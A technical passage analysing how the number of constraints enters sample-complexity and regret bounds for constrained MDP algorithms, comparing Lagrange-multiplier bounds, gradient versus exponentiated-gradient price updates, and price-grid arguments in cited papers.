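### Prices during learning can be larger than optimal prices

The Slater bound applies to λ*, but the multipliers can grow much larger while an algorithm runs. The router's first update raised the multiplier for flow 1 from zero to 0.6. With a hundred copies of the limit, each copy's multiplier rises by 0.6, so the total jumps to 60 in one round, although the optimal total is still 1. Dividing the step size by 100 restores the original path, but choosing that step size requires knowing that the constraints overlap.

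*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) shows that, under a condition on the problem, the sum of the Lagrange multipliers its algorithm uses stays below 20mH²/ζ² in every episode with high probability. For the two-flow router, with m = 2, H = 10 and ζ = 2.5, this bound is 640, while the bound H/ζ on the optimal multipliers is 4. The multipliers may stay far below 640, since the theorem gives only an upper bound. But a proof that multiplies an error by the current multipliers instead of the optimal ones can pick up a factor of m from this bound.

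### How many constraints need a price at all

Many of the m optimal multipliers can be zero. A constraint with slack at the optimum has a multiplier of zero, and a constraint that holds with equality can also have one if it is redundant. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, make this precise with the linear program for a discounted CMDP. The program has a variable q(s,a) for each state and action, equal to the share of discounted time that a policy spends on that pair. In addition to the m constraints, it has S balance equations, which tie the time spent in each state to the transitions that lead there.

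By standard linear-programming theory, an optimal solution exists at a corner of the feasible region. Jiang and Ye show that such a solution can have S + k non-zero variables, which the S balance equations and k of the cost limits determine uniquely. If every state is reachable, a deterministic policy uses S variables, one for the action it takes in each state. Each of the k limits adds one more action for the policy to mix in.

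There are only SA variables, so S + k ≤ SA and

k ≤ S(A−1).

Some optimal multiplier vector λ likewise has at most S(A−1) positive entries. Jiang and Ye do not state this limit, but it follows from counting the equations that define a corner of the dual program. The limit equals the number of free probabilities in a policy, A − 1 in each of S states. With 20 states and 5 actions, at most 80 constraints need a positive multiplier, however many constraints the problem has.

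This fact doesn't immediately help a learner, which can't identify those constraints in advance. Other optimal multiplier vectors may also spread the same total over many more constraints, as in the example with the duplicated limit.

### Bounding the prices by conditioning

Jiang and Ye also bound the multipliers through the linear equations at the optimal corner. Let z* hold the multipliers of the S balance equations, which can be negative. Their bound is

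Σᵢ λᵢ* + Σₛ |zₛ*| ≤ (S + m)/σ,

where σ measures how close the matrix of these equations is to being singular, meaning impossible to invert.

The factor S + m comes from converting between norms. The multipliers solve a square system of S + k equations whose right-hand sides are rewards between 0 and 1. The vector of rewards has Euclidean length at most √(S+k), and solving the system can stretch it by at most 1/σ. Converting the result from Euclidean length to a sum of absolute values costs another √(S+k), which gives (S+k)/σ, and k is at most m. (Jiang and Ye define σ as the smallest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix. For a matrix that isn't symmetric, the argument needs the smallest singular value, which can be smaller.)

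The Lagrange multipliers need not be large when σ is small. If two nearly identical constraints both hold with equality, two rows of the matrix can be almost parallel, which drives σ towards zero and the bound based on σ towards infinity. The Slater bound barely changes, because a policy with slack in one constraint has almost the same slack in the other.

Jiang and Ye's assumptions give a bound that does not depend on m. Every state is assumed to have an action that uses no resources, so a policy that always takes this action uses none of any budget. If α is the smallest budget, the prices sum to at most 1/α, and each |zₛ*| is at most 1/((1−γ)α). The absolute values of all the multipliers therefore sum to at most (1 + S/(1−γ))/α.

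They use the bound with σ to prove that total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of samples. Their algorithm first finds an optimal corner by removing variables and constraints one at a time and checking whether the estimated optimum changes by more than the possible estimation error. It then solves the corresponding linear equations again in every round, using the budget that remains. If early rounds use too much of a resource, the target for later rounds falls, so errors correct themselves. Solving the equations with the original budget each time would give regret of order √N after N samples of each state-action pair. With the adjustment, both the regret and the constraint violation are of order

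(S+m)³/(α·σ·min{σ², (1−γ)²Δ}) · log N.

The theorem as printed has log(N)/N, but the proof and the introduction give log N for the total. √Δ is the smallest change in the optimum that the algorithm must detect to find the right corner. The corresponding sample complexity grows like log²(1/ε)/ε instead of the usual 1/ε², but its constant also contains 1/ξ, where ξ is the smallest positive q(s,a) at the optimum.

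The improvement in ε therefore comes with a strong dependence on m and on the particular problem. With 20 states, going from one constraint to a hundred multiplies (S+m)³ by 187, even if σ and Δ stay the same. The bound on the multipliers contributes one factor of (S+m)/σ. The other two come from the number of samples needed before the estimated equations become reliable, which can be of order (S+m)²/σ².

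Much of this growth looks avoidable. The matrix has only S + k rows, so the proof appears to work with k in place of m, apart from logarithmic terms. This observation does not come from a cited paper. Since S + k is at most SA, the cubic factor would then be at most (SA)³. For 20 states, 5 actions and 10,000 constraints, this would replace a factor of about 10¹² with one of at most 10⁶.

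## How does the way prices are updated produce a factor of m, √m or √log m?

The optimal prices λ* are unknown, so a primal-dual algorithm adjusts its prices over T rounds. Its dual regret measures how much worse those prices did than a fixed price vector would have done. For the same CMDP, the standard bound on this regret can contain m, √m or √log m, depending on which price vectors are allowed and whether the updates are additive or multiplicative.

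An algorithm that has estimated a model from simulator samples can run any number of rounds on that model, so a factor of m, √m or √log m in the number of rounds adds computing time but requires no more samples. An online learner plays a real episode in every round, so the same factor appears in its regret and constraint violation.

### From dual regret to constraint violation

Write gᵢ(π) = Vᵢ(π) − bᵢ for the excess of cost i under policy π, which lies between −H and H. Let πₜ and λₜ be the policy and the price vector in round t. The dual regret against a fixed price vector λ is

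D(λ) = Σₜ Σᵢ (λᵢ − λₜ,ᵢ)·gᵢ(πₜ).

Suppose the algorithm finds the best policy for the current prices in every round. Then πₜ has at least as high a Lagrangian value as π*, and the value of π* is at least Vᵣ(π*) because π* exceeds no limit:

Vᵣ(πₜ) − Σᵢ λₜ,ᵢ·gᵢ(πₜ) ≥ Vᵣ(π*).

Averaging over the rounds and inserting the definition of D(λ) gives an inequality for the mixture policy π̄ that holds for every permitted λ:

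Vᵣ(π*) − Vᵣ(π̄) + Σᵢ λᵢ·gᵢ(π̄) ≤ D(λ)/T.

Setting λ = 0 bounds the lost reward by D(0)/T. To bound the violation of constraint i, let R be an upper bound on the sum of the optimal multipliers, such as the Slater bound H/ζ, and compare with

λ = λ* + R·eᵢ,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. By strong duality, a policy that breaks limits can't gain more reward than λ* charges for the excesses, so Vᵣ(π*) − Vᵣ(π̄) + Σⱼ λⱼ*·gⱼ(π̄) is never negative. Dropping it from the inequality leaves

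gᵢ(π̄) ≤ D(λ* + R·eᵢ)/(R·T).

The entries of this comparison vector sum to at most 2R, so the permitted region only has to contain the non-negative price vectors whose entries sum to at most 2R. Buckley and colleagues use a similar comparison vector, λ* + (U − λᵢ*)·eᵢ, which raises one price to its cap U and leaves the others at their optimal values. Its entries sum to at most U + R.

### Gradient steps: m on a box, √m on a ball

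The usual price update is projected gradient ascent, which adds η·gᵢ(πₜ) to each price and then moves to the nearest permitted price vector. Moving to the nearest point of a convex region can't increase the distance to any other point of that region. Expanding the square therefore gives

‖λₜ₊₁ − λ‖² ≤ ‖λₜ − λ‖² − 2η·Σᵢ (λᵢ − λₜ,ᵢ)·gᵢ(πₜ) + η²·‖g(πₜ)‖²,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. Summed over all rounds, the squared distances cancel except for the first and the last. If G is the largest possible length of the vector of excesses,

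D(λ) ≤ ‖λ₁ − λ‖²/(2η) + η·G²·T/2.

If the starting point is at most a distance W from λ, the best step size is W/(G√T), and the bound becomes W·G·√T.

All m excesses can be as large as H together, so G = H√m. The distance W depends on the region. In the box [0,U]^m, opposite corners are U√m apart, and the two factors of √m multiply to give

D ≤ m·U·H·√T.

Buckley and colleagues derive the same factor differently. They treat each multiplier as a separate one-dimensional problem with a regret of U√T/(1−γ), apart from a rounding term, and add up the m regrets.

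Now restrict the prices to the non-negative part of a Euclidean ball of radius U and start at zero. Then W = U, and

D ≤ √m·U·H·√T.

The simplex-shaped region from the previous section, where the prices sum to at most U, lies inside this ball, so the same bound holds for gradient steps there. Choosing the smaller region removes one factor of √m. The other remains because the excesses are measured by their Euclidean length, which grows like √m even though no single excess is larger than H.

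Miryoosefi and Jin normalise the costs so that the whole cost vector lies in the unit ball. G then does not grow with m, and this √m appears only when a user converts the costs back to their original scale.

### Multiplicative steps: √log m

The remaining √m disappears if the algorithm multiplies its prices instead of adding to them. This method is called exponentiated gradient, multiplicative weights or Hedge, depending on the field. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, use it in the following form. For each constraint, the algorithm keeps a running total θᵢ, equal to η times the sum of all past excesses of cost i, and sets

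λᵢ = U·exp(θᵢ)/(1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)).

The 1 in the denominator comes from a slack coordinate, an imaginary constraint whose excess is always zero. This coordinate holds whatever part of U the prices don't, so the prices can sum to anything below U. Without it, they would always sum to exactly U, even when every limit was easy to meet.

In the router with two flows, the optimal multipliers sum to R = 2, so U = 2R = 4. The three shares of U start out equal, so both prices are 1.33. At these prices, serving either flow is worth the same, and more than serving a bulk packet. Suppose the algorithm gives all ten slots to flow 1. Flow 1 then waits 7 slots less than its limit and flow 2 waits 2 slots more than its limit, so with η = 0.1 the prices become 0.73 and 1.80. In the next round flow 2 gets every slot, and the prices become 1.21 and 0.99. Over the two rounds, their total has fallen from 2.67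 to 2.20, closer to the optimal total of 2.

To bound the dual regret, follow the denominator, call it Z, from round to round. It starts at m + 1 because every θᵢ is zero. Let pₜ,ᵢ = λₜ,ᵢ/U be the share of constraint i in round t. One round multiplies Z by the average of exp(η·gᵢ(πₜ)), weighted by these shares and with the slack coordinate included. Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the average exponential of a bounded quantity, limits this factor to

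exp(η·Σᵢ pₜ,ᵢ·gᵢ(πₜ) + η²H²/2).

After T rounds, Z is also at least as large as any one of its terms exp(θᵢ). Taking logarithms of both facts gives

η·Σₜ gᵢ(πₜ) ≤ ln(m+1) + η·Σₜ Σⱼ pₜ,ⱼ·gⱼ(πₜ) + η²H²T/2.

Dividing by η and multiplying by U turns this into a bound on the dual regret against the vector that puts the whole of U on constraint i. The same bound holds when the comparison puts everything on the slack coordinate, which means zero prices. D(λ) is linear in λ, so the bound extends to every mixture of these vectors, and λ* + R·eᵢ is one of them. With the best step size, η = √(2·ln(m+1)/T)/H, the result is

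D ≤ U·H·√(2T·ln(m+1)).

The number of constraints enters the bound only through the starting value of Z, which appears inside a logarithm. Agarwal and colleagues prove the bound with a constant of 2 where this derivation has √2.

The logarithm depends on measuring the prices λᵢ by their sum and the excesses gᵢ by the largest one. The weighted sum Σᵢ λᵢ·gᵢ is at most the product of these two quantities, whatever m is. The Slater margin bounds the sum of the optimal prices, and the scale of the costs bounds each excess. Exponentiated gradient uses these two bounds, while gradient steps measure the excesses by their Euclidean length instead.

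### How many rounds the factor costs

Set U = 2R in all three cases and write c for the factor that depends on m. The conversion at the start of this section then gives

lost reward ≤ 2R·H·c/√T and violation of any constraint ≤ 2H·c/√T.

The algorithm therefore needs 4H²c²/ε² rounds to keep every violation below ε. The table gives this number for H = 10, ε = 0.1 and m = 100.

| Permitted prices | Update | c | c at m = 100 | Rounds |
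|---|---|---|---|---|
| box | gradient | m | 100 | 400 million |
| Euclidean ball | gradient | √m | 10 | 4 million |
| simplex with slack | exponentiated gradient | √(2·ln(m+1)) | 3.0 | 370,000 |

With 10,000 constraints, the last figure only doubles, to 740,000, while the first rises to 4 trillion. Exponentiated gradient has a better bound than gradient steps on a ball when there are three or more constraints, and a slightly worse one when there are one or two.

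These are upper bounds, and the one for the box is looser than it needs to be. (The following argument does not come from a cited paper.) The factor m uses the distance between opposite corners, but an algorithm that starts with all prices at zero is never compared with the far corner. The comparison vector λ* + R·eᵢ has a Euclidean length of at most 2R, so with the box left as it is,

D ≤ (2R)²/(2η) + η·m·H²·T/2.

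With the step size 2R/(H√(mT)), this becomes 2R·H·√(mT), the same bound as for the ball. The step size of Buckley and colleagues, U(1−γ)/√T, lacks the factor 1/√m. Including that factor and bounding the distances jointly would remove one √m from the dual regret without changing the region, at least if rounding is ignored. Their algorithm would then need on the order of m rounds instead of m². Removing the other √m requires a multiplicative update.

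The polynomial factor at this step therefore reflects a choice of region, update and comparison, and the constrained problem does not require it.

### The range of the price-weighted reward

The region matters in a second way that no step size can repair. If r and every cᵢ lie in [0,1], the price-weighted reward r − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ can fall anywhere between −Σᵢ λᵢ and 1. The width of that range is at most

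- 1 + mU on the box,
- 1 + √m·U on the ball,
- 1 + U on the simplex.

With U = 2R = 4 and m = 100, the three widths are 401, 41 and 5. A network can come close to the width of 401. If a router serves one of its 100 flows in each slot, the other 99 wait, so the costs of a single slot add up to 99. The prices may stay well below their caps in an actual run, but a worst-case proof must cover the case where they don't.

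The width of the range hardly matters for some methods. An exact planner finds the same policy when the reward is multiplied by 80. Buckley and colleagues plan in an estimated model and measure the error of each cost on its own scale, so the width appears only inside a logarithm.

A method that learns values directly from the price-weighted reward is more exposed. A user of a standard bound for rewards in [0,1] has to divide the reward by its width, apply the bound and multiply the error by the width again. On the box with 100 constraints, the error bound is then 80 times as large as on the simplex, and at the usual 1/ε² rate the method needs about 6,400 times as many samples. (This comparison does not come from a cited paper.)

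Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, analyse a method of this kind that learns from a fixed data set and updates the prices by exponentiated gradient. In each round it fits the long-run value of the price-weighted cost by repeated regression. If C̄ bounds the main cost, Ḡ each constraint cost and B the sum of the prices, the values have a range of C̄ + BḠ, which does not contain m. The required amount of data grows with the fourth power of this range, while m itself enters only through log(m+1).

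A box with cap B would change the range to C̄ + mBḠ. For C̄ = Ḡ, B = 4 and m = 100, the range would again be 80 times as large, and its fourth power 41 million times as large. Le and colleagues do not make this comparison. A box would also loosen the bound on evaluation error. If the estimates of the main cost and of every constraint cost are each off by at most ε, the Lagrangian is off by at most (1 + Σᵢ λᵢ)·ε. This bound is (1 + B)·ε in the proof by Le and colleagues and would be (1 + mB)·ε on a box.

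### Fair classification and batch learning

Le and colleagues took their price update from Agarwal and colleagues' work on fair classification, which often involves many constraints. The goal there is to find the most accurate classifier that treats groups alike. One definition of fairness, demographic parity, requires every group to have the same rate of positive predictions as the population, which takes two inequalities per group, one for each direction. The problem has no states or transitions, but the primal-dual loop is the same as in a CMDP, with classifiers in place of policies.

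Their algorithm comes within ν of a saddle point after at most

4ρ²B²·log(m+1)/ν²

rounds, where ρ is the largest violation that any classifier can commit and B again limits the sum of the prices. For demographic parity ρ is at most 2. Going from two groups to 200 raises the number of constraints from 4 to 400, and the bound on the number of rounds by a factor of 3.7.

In the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues also try a plain grid search over prices. On an income data set with four groups, the grid would need three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, a second definition of fairness. They say both would take a prohibitive amount of computation, which the multiplicative update avoids. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness in Binary and Multi-class Classification Tasks* (2026) extends the exponentiated-gradient method to more than two classes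 and to several definitions of fairness at once, with the same kind of regret guarantee.

For constrained reinforcement learning, Le and colleagues state the comparison directly: exponentiated gradient has a regret of order √(T·log m), and online gradient descent one of order √(mT). Their method closes the gap between the two sides of the saddle-point problem to ω within 16B²Ḡ²·log(m+1)/ω² rounds. (Anyone implementing it should take the update from Agarwal and colleagues, since the version printed by Le and colleagues has a reversed sign and would lower the price of a violated constraint.)

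Their experiments have too few constraints to test the logarithmic dependence on m, because with one or two constraints, m, √m and √(2·ln(m+1)) are all between 1 and 2. The first experiment is an 8 × 8 grid world with a single constraint, a limit of 0.1 on the cost of stepping into a hole. The second is a simulated racing car with limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane. The learned policies met all of these limits, and the car drove about as well as one trained without them.

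The algorithms in both papers measure the gap in every round and stop once it is small enough, so the worst-case number of rounds is only an upper bound. One side of the gap is easy to compute once all excesses are known, because the worst price vector puts all the weight on the most violated constraint, or is zero if no constraint is violated.

Vaswani and colleagues' simulator-based algorithm allows the same change. They point out that it does not require gradient descent and works with any price update whose dual regret grows more slowly than T, as long as the prices are still projected and rounded. They analyze a single constraint, for which the choice of update makes little difference.

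### Doing without the optimal multipliers

Agarwal and colleagues and Le and colleagues convert dual regret into violation more crudely than the argument with λ* + R·eᵢ. They compare with a vector that puts the whole of B on the worst constraint, and they bound whatever accuracy or cost advantage the output gains by breaking limits by the largest difference possible. For Agarwal and colleagues, whose error rate lies between 0 and 1, the violation on the training data is then at most

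(1 + 2ν)/B.

The corresponding lemma of Le and colleagues gives 2(C̄ + ω)/B. Their main theorem replaces C̄ with the larger C̄ + BḠ, which adds a term 2Ḡ that does not shrink as B grows, so the lemma is more useful.

The crude conversion requires no Slater margin and no bound on λ*, but it needs a large B. Even at an exact saddle point, keeping the violation to at most 0.01 requires B = 100. In general, B has to grow like 1/ε. The number of rounds grows like B²/ν², so it rises from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε⁴. Agarwal and colleagues accept this increase, and with n training examples and the usual statistical error of order 1/√n, their settings lead to about n²·log m rounds. The relaxed-feasibility algorithms of Vaswani and colleagues and Buckley and colleagues make the same trade-off, with a cap of order 1/ε and of order 1/ε⁴ rounds. In every case, the trade-off changes the dependence on ε but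 not on m.

### Bandits with knapsacks

A looser parallel is bandits with knapsacks, a problem about limited resources. An algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several actions, each of which earns a reward and uses up some of d resources, and the process stops when any resource runs out. An example is a shop with limited stock that experiments with prices. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) treats the problem as a repeated game built from the Lagrangian, in which one learning algorithm picks actions and another picks resources.

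When rewards and consumption can change arbitrarily over time, no algorithm can keep its regret small relative to T. Suppose the budget covers half of the rounds, and the only useful action earns ½ per round in the first half and either 1 or 0 per round in the second. However much budget the algorithm saves for the second half, the best fixed mixture of actions earns at least 5/4 times as much as the algorithm in one of the two cases. Theorists therefore bound the ratio of the two rewards, called the competitive ratio, instead of their difference. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this ratio must grow at least as fast as log T, even with two actions and one resource.

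The dependence on the number of resources, d, has fallen from linear to logarithmic. In *Online Learning with Vector Costs and Bandits with Knapsacks*, Kesselheim and Singla (2020) prove a ratio of order log d · log T, compared with the d · log T they attribute to Immorlica and colleagues. An October 2019 revision by Immorlica and colleagues also reports a weaker dependence on d than their conference version. Kesselheim and Singla get the logarithmic dependence by solving a more general problem, in which each action has a vector of d costs and the algorithm tries to keep a norm of their running total small.

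This is weaker evidence about CMDPs than the two papers on exponentiated gradient, because a competitive ratio multiplies the reward, whereas regret is subtracted from it. The game of Immorlica and colleagues also already involves picking among resources, which amounts to spreading a fixed total weight over a simplex, so the linear factor can't come from keeping prices in a box. The result is still relevant because a polynomial dependence on the number of limits, in a proof based on the Lagrangian, turned out to be removable.

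### What the algorithm has to know

Exponentiated gradient needs the total U in advance, and the conversion to a violation bound needs U to be at least 2R. If R is smaller than the sum of the optimal multipliers, λ* + R·eᵢ may fall outside the permitted region and the guarantee no longer applies. If R is too large, the violation bound stays the same, because R cancels, but the bound on the lost reward grows in proportion to R. Doubling R then quadruples the number of rounds needed to guarantee the same reward and, when R is large, almost doubles the range of the price-weighted reward.

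A box has the same difficulty, since its cap must exceed the largest optimal multiplier. Both caps are usually set using the Slater margin ζ. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that ζ is hard to estimate in practice, but any positive lower bound on it can be used instead, which makes the sample bound larger. For a single constraint, Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 using about SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) additional samples, up to logarithmic factors. Their relaxed-feasibility algorithm already needs SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, so estimating ζ adds relatively few when ε is much smaller than ζ.

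With many constraints, multiplicative weights can estimate ζ without a cap. (This method is not from a cited paper, though its ingredients are standard.) Give each constraint a weight, with the weights summing to 1. In every round, find the policy with the largest weighted slack in the estimated model, then increase the weights of the constraints in which it leaves little slack. Some policy leaves at least ζ in every constraint, so the weighted slack found in each round is at least ζ. By the same argument as for the prices, the mixture of all T policies leaves a slack of at least

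ζ − H·√(2·ln(m)/T)

in every constraint. The algorithm can stop once the smallest slack of its mixture is at least as large as the term with the square root, because the true margin is then at most twice that slack. When ζ is a quarter of H, as in the two-flow router, 89 rounds guarantee a slack of at least ζ/2. With 100 constraints and the same ratio, 590 rounds do.

Whichever update the algorithm uses, it needs the excess of every constraint in every round, so the work of measuring these excesses remains proportional to m. The method of Le and colleagues runs a separate policy evaluation for each constraint in each round, so with a hundred constraints most of its computation would go into evaluating them.

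## Why do some simulator-based bounds grow as m or m³?

A simulator-based algorithm can update its Lagrange multipliers any number of times without drawing new samples. Even so, Buckley and colleagues' sample bounds grow as m under relaxed feasibility and as m³ under strict feasibility. One factor of m comes from a grid of multiplier vectors that their proof has to cover. The other two factors in the strict bound come from overestimating the reward lost by aiming below the constraint limits, and an inequality in the same paper is enough to remove them.

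### The algorithm for one constraint

Buckley and colleagues extend an algorithm that Vaswani and colleagues designed for a single constraint. It knows the reward and cost of every state and action, but not the transition probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Draw N next states from the simulator for each state and action, and use the observed frequencies as an estimated model.
2. Add a random bonus between 0 and ω to the reward of each state and action.
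3. In each of T rounds, find the best policy in the estimated model at the current price. Then adjust the price by a gradient step, clip it to the interval [0,U] and round it to the nearest multiple of a small number ε₁.
4. Output the mixture of the T policies.

Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm loosens the limit by 3ε/8 so that sampling error doesn't rule out the best policy π*. The output's true cost can then exceed the true limit by up to ε: 3ε/8 from the loosening, ε/4 from stopping the loop after finitely many rounds, and 3ε/8 from estimation error. The reward can also fall short of π*'s by up to ε, with ε/4 each from the random bonuses, stopping the loop, estimating the value of π*, and estimating the value of the mixture.

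The estimation error in a policy's value is at most of order √(C/(N(1−γ)³)), where C is a logarithm. To push it below a fixed fraction of ε, the algorithm needs N of order C/((1−γ)³ε²). Over all SA pairs of states and actions, the total is

SA/((1−γ)³ε²)

samples, up to logarithms.

Under strict feasibility, the algorithm tightens the limit by an amount Δ instead. The unfinished loop can exceed the tightened limit by Δ/5, and estimation error can add another 4Δ/5, so the true cost stays within the true limit. But tightening the limit reduces reward. If the router aims for flow 1 to wait at most 6.9 slots instead of 7, it sends 0.1 fewer bulk packets. Vaswani and colleagues bound the loss by 2Δλ*. The factor of 2 arises because the estimated cost of π* may be too high by Δ, so they compare a limit tightened by Δ with one loosened by Δ.

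The optimal price λ* is at most 2(1+ω)/(ζ(1−γ)), so Δ = εζ(1−γ)/40 keeps the loss below ε/5. The cost estimates now need an accuracy of order Δ, and putting Δ in place of ε in the sample count gives

SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

With 1/(1−γ) = 10 and ζ = 2.5, this is 16 times the relaxed rate, ignoring constants. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the increase in general.

### Why the prices lie on a grid

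The error bound √(C/(N(1−γ)³)) follows from standard inequalities for any policy chosen before sampling, but the algorithm uses the samples to choose its policies. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues therefore make the estimates accurate for every policy at once, which introduces an extra factor of S. Vaswani and colleagues avoid that factor with a technique that Li, Wei and colleagues developed for unconstrained problems.

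The proof changes the estimated model at one state s and action a so that a always leads back to s and gives an adjustable reward u. The changed model doesn't use the N samples from this pair, so its best policy doesn't depend on them and the standard inequalities apply. For one value of u, the changed model has the same best policy as the original estimated model. That value depends on the samples, so the proof considers a list of closely spaced values.

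The list works only if the best action in every state beats the second best by at least some gap ι. Changing u by less than ι(1−γ)/2 then leaves the best policy unchanged, so the algorithm's policy must be the best policy for some value on the list. The proof then takes a union bound over the list and all SA state-action pairs. The list's length is proportional to 1/ι, so a smaller gap raises the number of samples only through log(1/ι).

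There is no gap when two actions are equally good, and the price loop moves towards exactly such ties. If only flow 1 had a limit, the router would prefer bulk traffic at any price below 1 and flow 1 at any price above 1. At the optimal price of 1 it is indifferent, which is why the best policy can mix the two. The random bonuses shift the tie to an unpredictable price nearby, but somewhere between 0 and U a tie remains. Rounding gets around this, because a tie at a random position will probably miss every price on a finite grid. (The router illustration does not come from a cited paper.)

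With n grid points, the gap is at least

ι = ωδ(1−γ)/(30·n·SA²)

at all of them together, with probability at least 1 − δ/10. For one constraint n is about U/ε₁, and even a billion grid points add only 21 to log(1/ι). The estimation bound also has to hold at every grid point, since the samples influence which prices occur. Strictly, this adds log n a second time, which changes the constant in the published bound but not its order. (That remark, too, does not come from a cited paper.)

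### The grid in m dimensions

Buckley and colleagues round each of the m prices separately. The grid then has

n = (U/ε₁)^m points, and log n = m·log(U/ε₁).

The number of samples is proportional to the logarithm C, which contains log n, so the relaxed bound becomes

m·SA/((1−γ)³ε²).

The m cost estimates must also be accurate together, but that union bound contributes only log m.

Their proof sets U = 16/(ε(1−γ)) and a spacing of ε₁ = ε²(1−γ)²/(96m), which has to be so fine because rounding errors accumulate over the rounds. Each price can then take 1536m/(ε³(1−γ)³) values. The table evaluates the logarithm for S = 20, A = 5, 1/(1−γ) = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. (The figures are calculations from the published constants.)

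| Constraints m | Values per price | m·log(U/ε₁) | Whole logarithm | Relative to m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 21 | 66 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 235 | 282 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 2,576 | 2,626 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 28,060 | 28,112 | 424 |

A hundred constraints need only 40 times as many samples as one, because two thirds of the logarithm at m = 1 does not depend on the Lagrange multipliers. Beyond a hundred constraints, the number of samples grows slightly faster than in proportion to m.

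For a hundred constraints, the grid has about 10¹¹¹⁹ points. A run visits at most T of them, but the samples determine which ones, so the proof has to cover every point. The gap it guarantees is about 10⁻¹¹²⁸, which is far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to resolve, so the theorem applies to a planner that computes exactly.

Two changes to the algorithm, neither from a cited paper, would make the grid smaller or unnecessary. The first is to draw fresh samples in every round. The price vector then depends only on earlier samples, so it is fixed with respect to the new ones and the proof needs no cover. With multiplicative price updates, the number of rounds grows like log m, and so would the number of samples. But drawing new samples in each of the roughly 1/ε² rounds would raise the total from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε⁴. Ignoring ζ and the horizon, this change reduces the total only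 when m is larger than about 1/ε².

The other change concerns overlapping constraints. If an operator enters the same limit a hundred times, the grid has a hundred dimensions, although only the sum of the hundred prices affects the policy. More generally, the policy depends on the prices only through the price-weighted cost Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ of each state and action, so an algorithm could round this function instead of every price. Up to further logarithms, the logarithm would then be proportional to the number of linearly independent cost functions, which is 1 for the duplicated limit.

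### The extra m² comes from the tightened limits

Under strict feasibility, the bound of Buckley and colleagues is

m³·SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

In their discussion, they attribute the additional m² to the union bound over the price grid, whose logarithm they describe as being squared later in the proof. The calculation in their Appendix D is different. It requires N to be of order

C/((1−γ)³Δ²),

where C is proportional to m and appears only once. What gets squared is Δ, and the appendix sets

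Δ = εζ(1−γ)/(40m).

C therefore contributes one factor of m and 1/Δ² contributes two. (The theorem in the main text gives a tightening of εζ(1−γ)/20, without m, but the cube follows from the value in the appendix.)

Another calculation in the same appendix confirms where the square comes from. It covers π* and the policy with the most slack. Neither policy depends on the samples, so estimating them requires no grid of Lagrange multipliers, yet the required number of samples still contains m²·log m.

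The m in Δ comes from the bound on lost reward. With several constraints, tightening every limit by 2Δ lowers the reward by at most 2Δ·Σᵢ λᵢ*, and the proof of Lemma 9 leads to this sum. But the lemma states the loss as 2Δ·m times the smallest multiplier, which can't be right in general. If one limit has slack at the optimum, its multiplier is zero, and the lemma would imply that tightening all the other limits loses no reward.

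Lemma 8 uses the same expression in the overall bound on reward. Appendix D then replaces the smallest multiplier with an upper bound on the largest, 2(1+ω)/(ζ(1−γ)). This makes the inequality valid, because a sum of m multipliers is at most m times the largest, but it can overstate the loss by a factor of m.

The overstatement is avoidable, because the proof of Lemma 7 gives the same upper bound for the whole sum. This gives

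2Δ·Σᵢ λᵢ* ≤ 4(1+ω)Δ/(ζ(1−γ)).

With Δ = εζ(1−γ)/40, the right-hand side is (1+ω)ε/10. This is at most ε/5, the limit on this loss in the proof. So m constraints need no more tightening than one constraint, and Δ is the same as in the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues.

The remaining conditions still hold with the larger Δ. Lemma 8 asks for estimated costs within 4Δ/5 of the truth for the mixture and within Δ for π*, and a larger Δ makes both easier to achieve. Lemma 7 needs Δ to be less than half the margin, and Δ is at most ζ/40. The number of samples becomes

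m·SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²),

with m in place of m³. This correction does not come from a cited paper.

Tightening all hundred copies of flow 1's limit by Δ lowers the router's reward by Δ, the same as tightening a single copy. The original argument can overcount this loss as 100Δ because it multiplies the largest multiplier by the number of constraints. To compensate, the published algorithm tightens each limit by only a hundredth as much, which is 0.000006 instead of 0.0006 in the small problem with ζ = 2.5. It must then estimate every cost a hundred times more precisely, which takes 10,000 times as many samples.

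The corrected bound is linear in m only if the common slack ζ stays fixed. If ζ falls as 1/m, as when m flows leave a fixed number of slots for bulk traffic, the factor 1/ζ² contributes another m². The corrected bound then grows like m³, and the published one like m⁵. Unlike the m² that the correction removes, this factor arises because the network's limits become harder to satisfy together.

### Rounds of planning are not samples

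Buckley and colleagues also state how many rounds their algorithm runs: of order

m²/((1−γ)⁴ε⁴) under relaxed feasibility and m⁴/((1−γ)⁶ζ⁴ε²) under strict feasibility.

These powers of m describe how much computation the algorithm needs, not how much data, but they can still make it impractical. In the small problem, the algorithm needs 3.3 × 10¹² rounds in the relaxed setting with one constraint and 3.3 × 10¹⁶ with a hundred, and it solves a complete Markov decision process in each round.

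The m² comes from squaring the factor of m in the dual regret on a box. The m⁴ appears because the strict algorithm runs its loop to an accuracy of Δ/5, and Δ contains a factor of 1/m. With the larger Δ, the strict algorithm's iteration count also falls to m². A smaller step size or multiplicative updates would reduce this count further, but the number of samples would still depend on m because the proof would have to cover the same m-dimensional set of dual variables.

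### The price in states and the price in constraints

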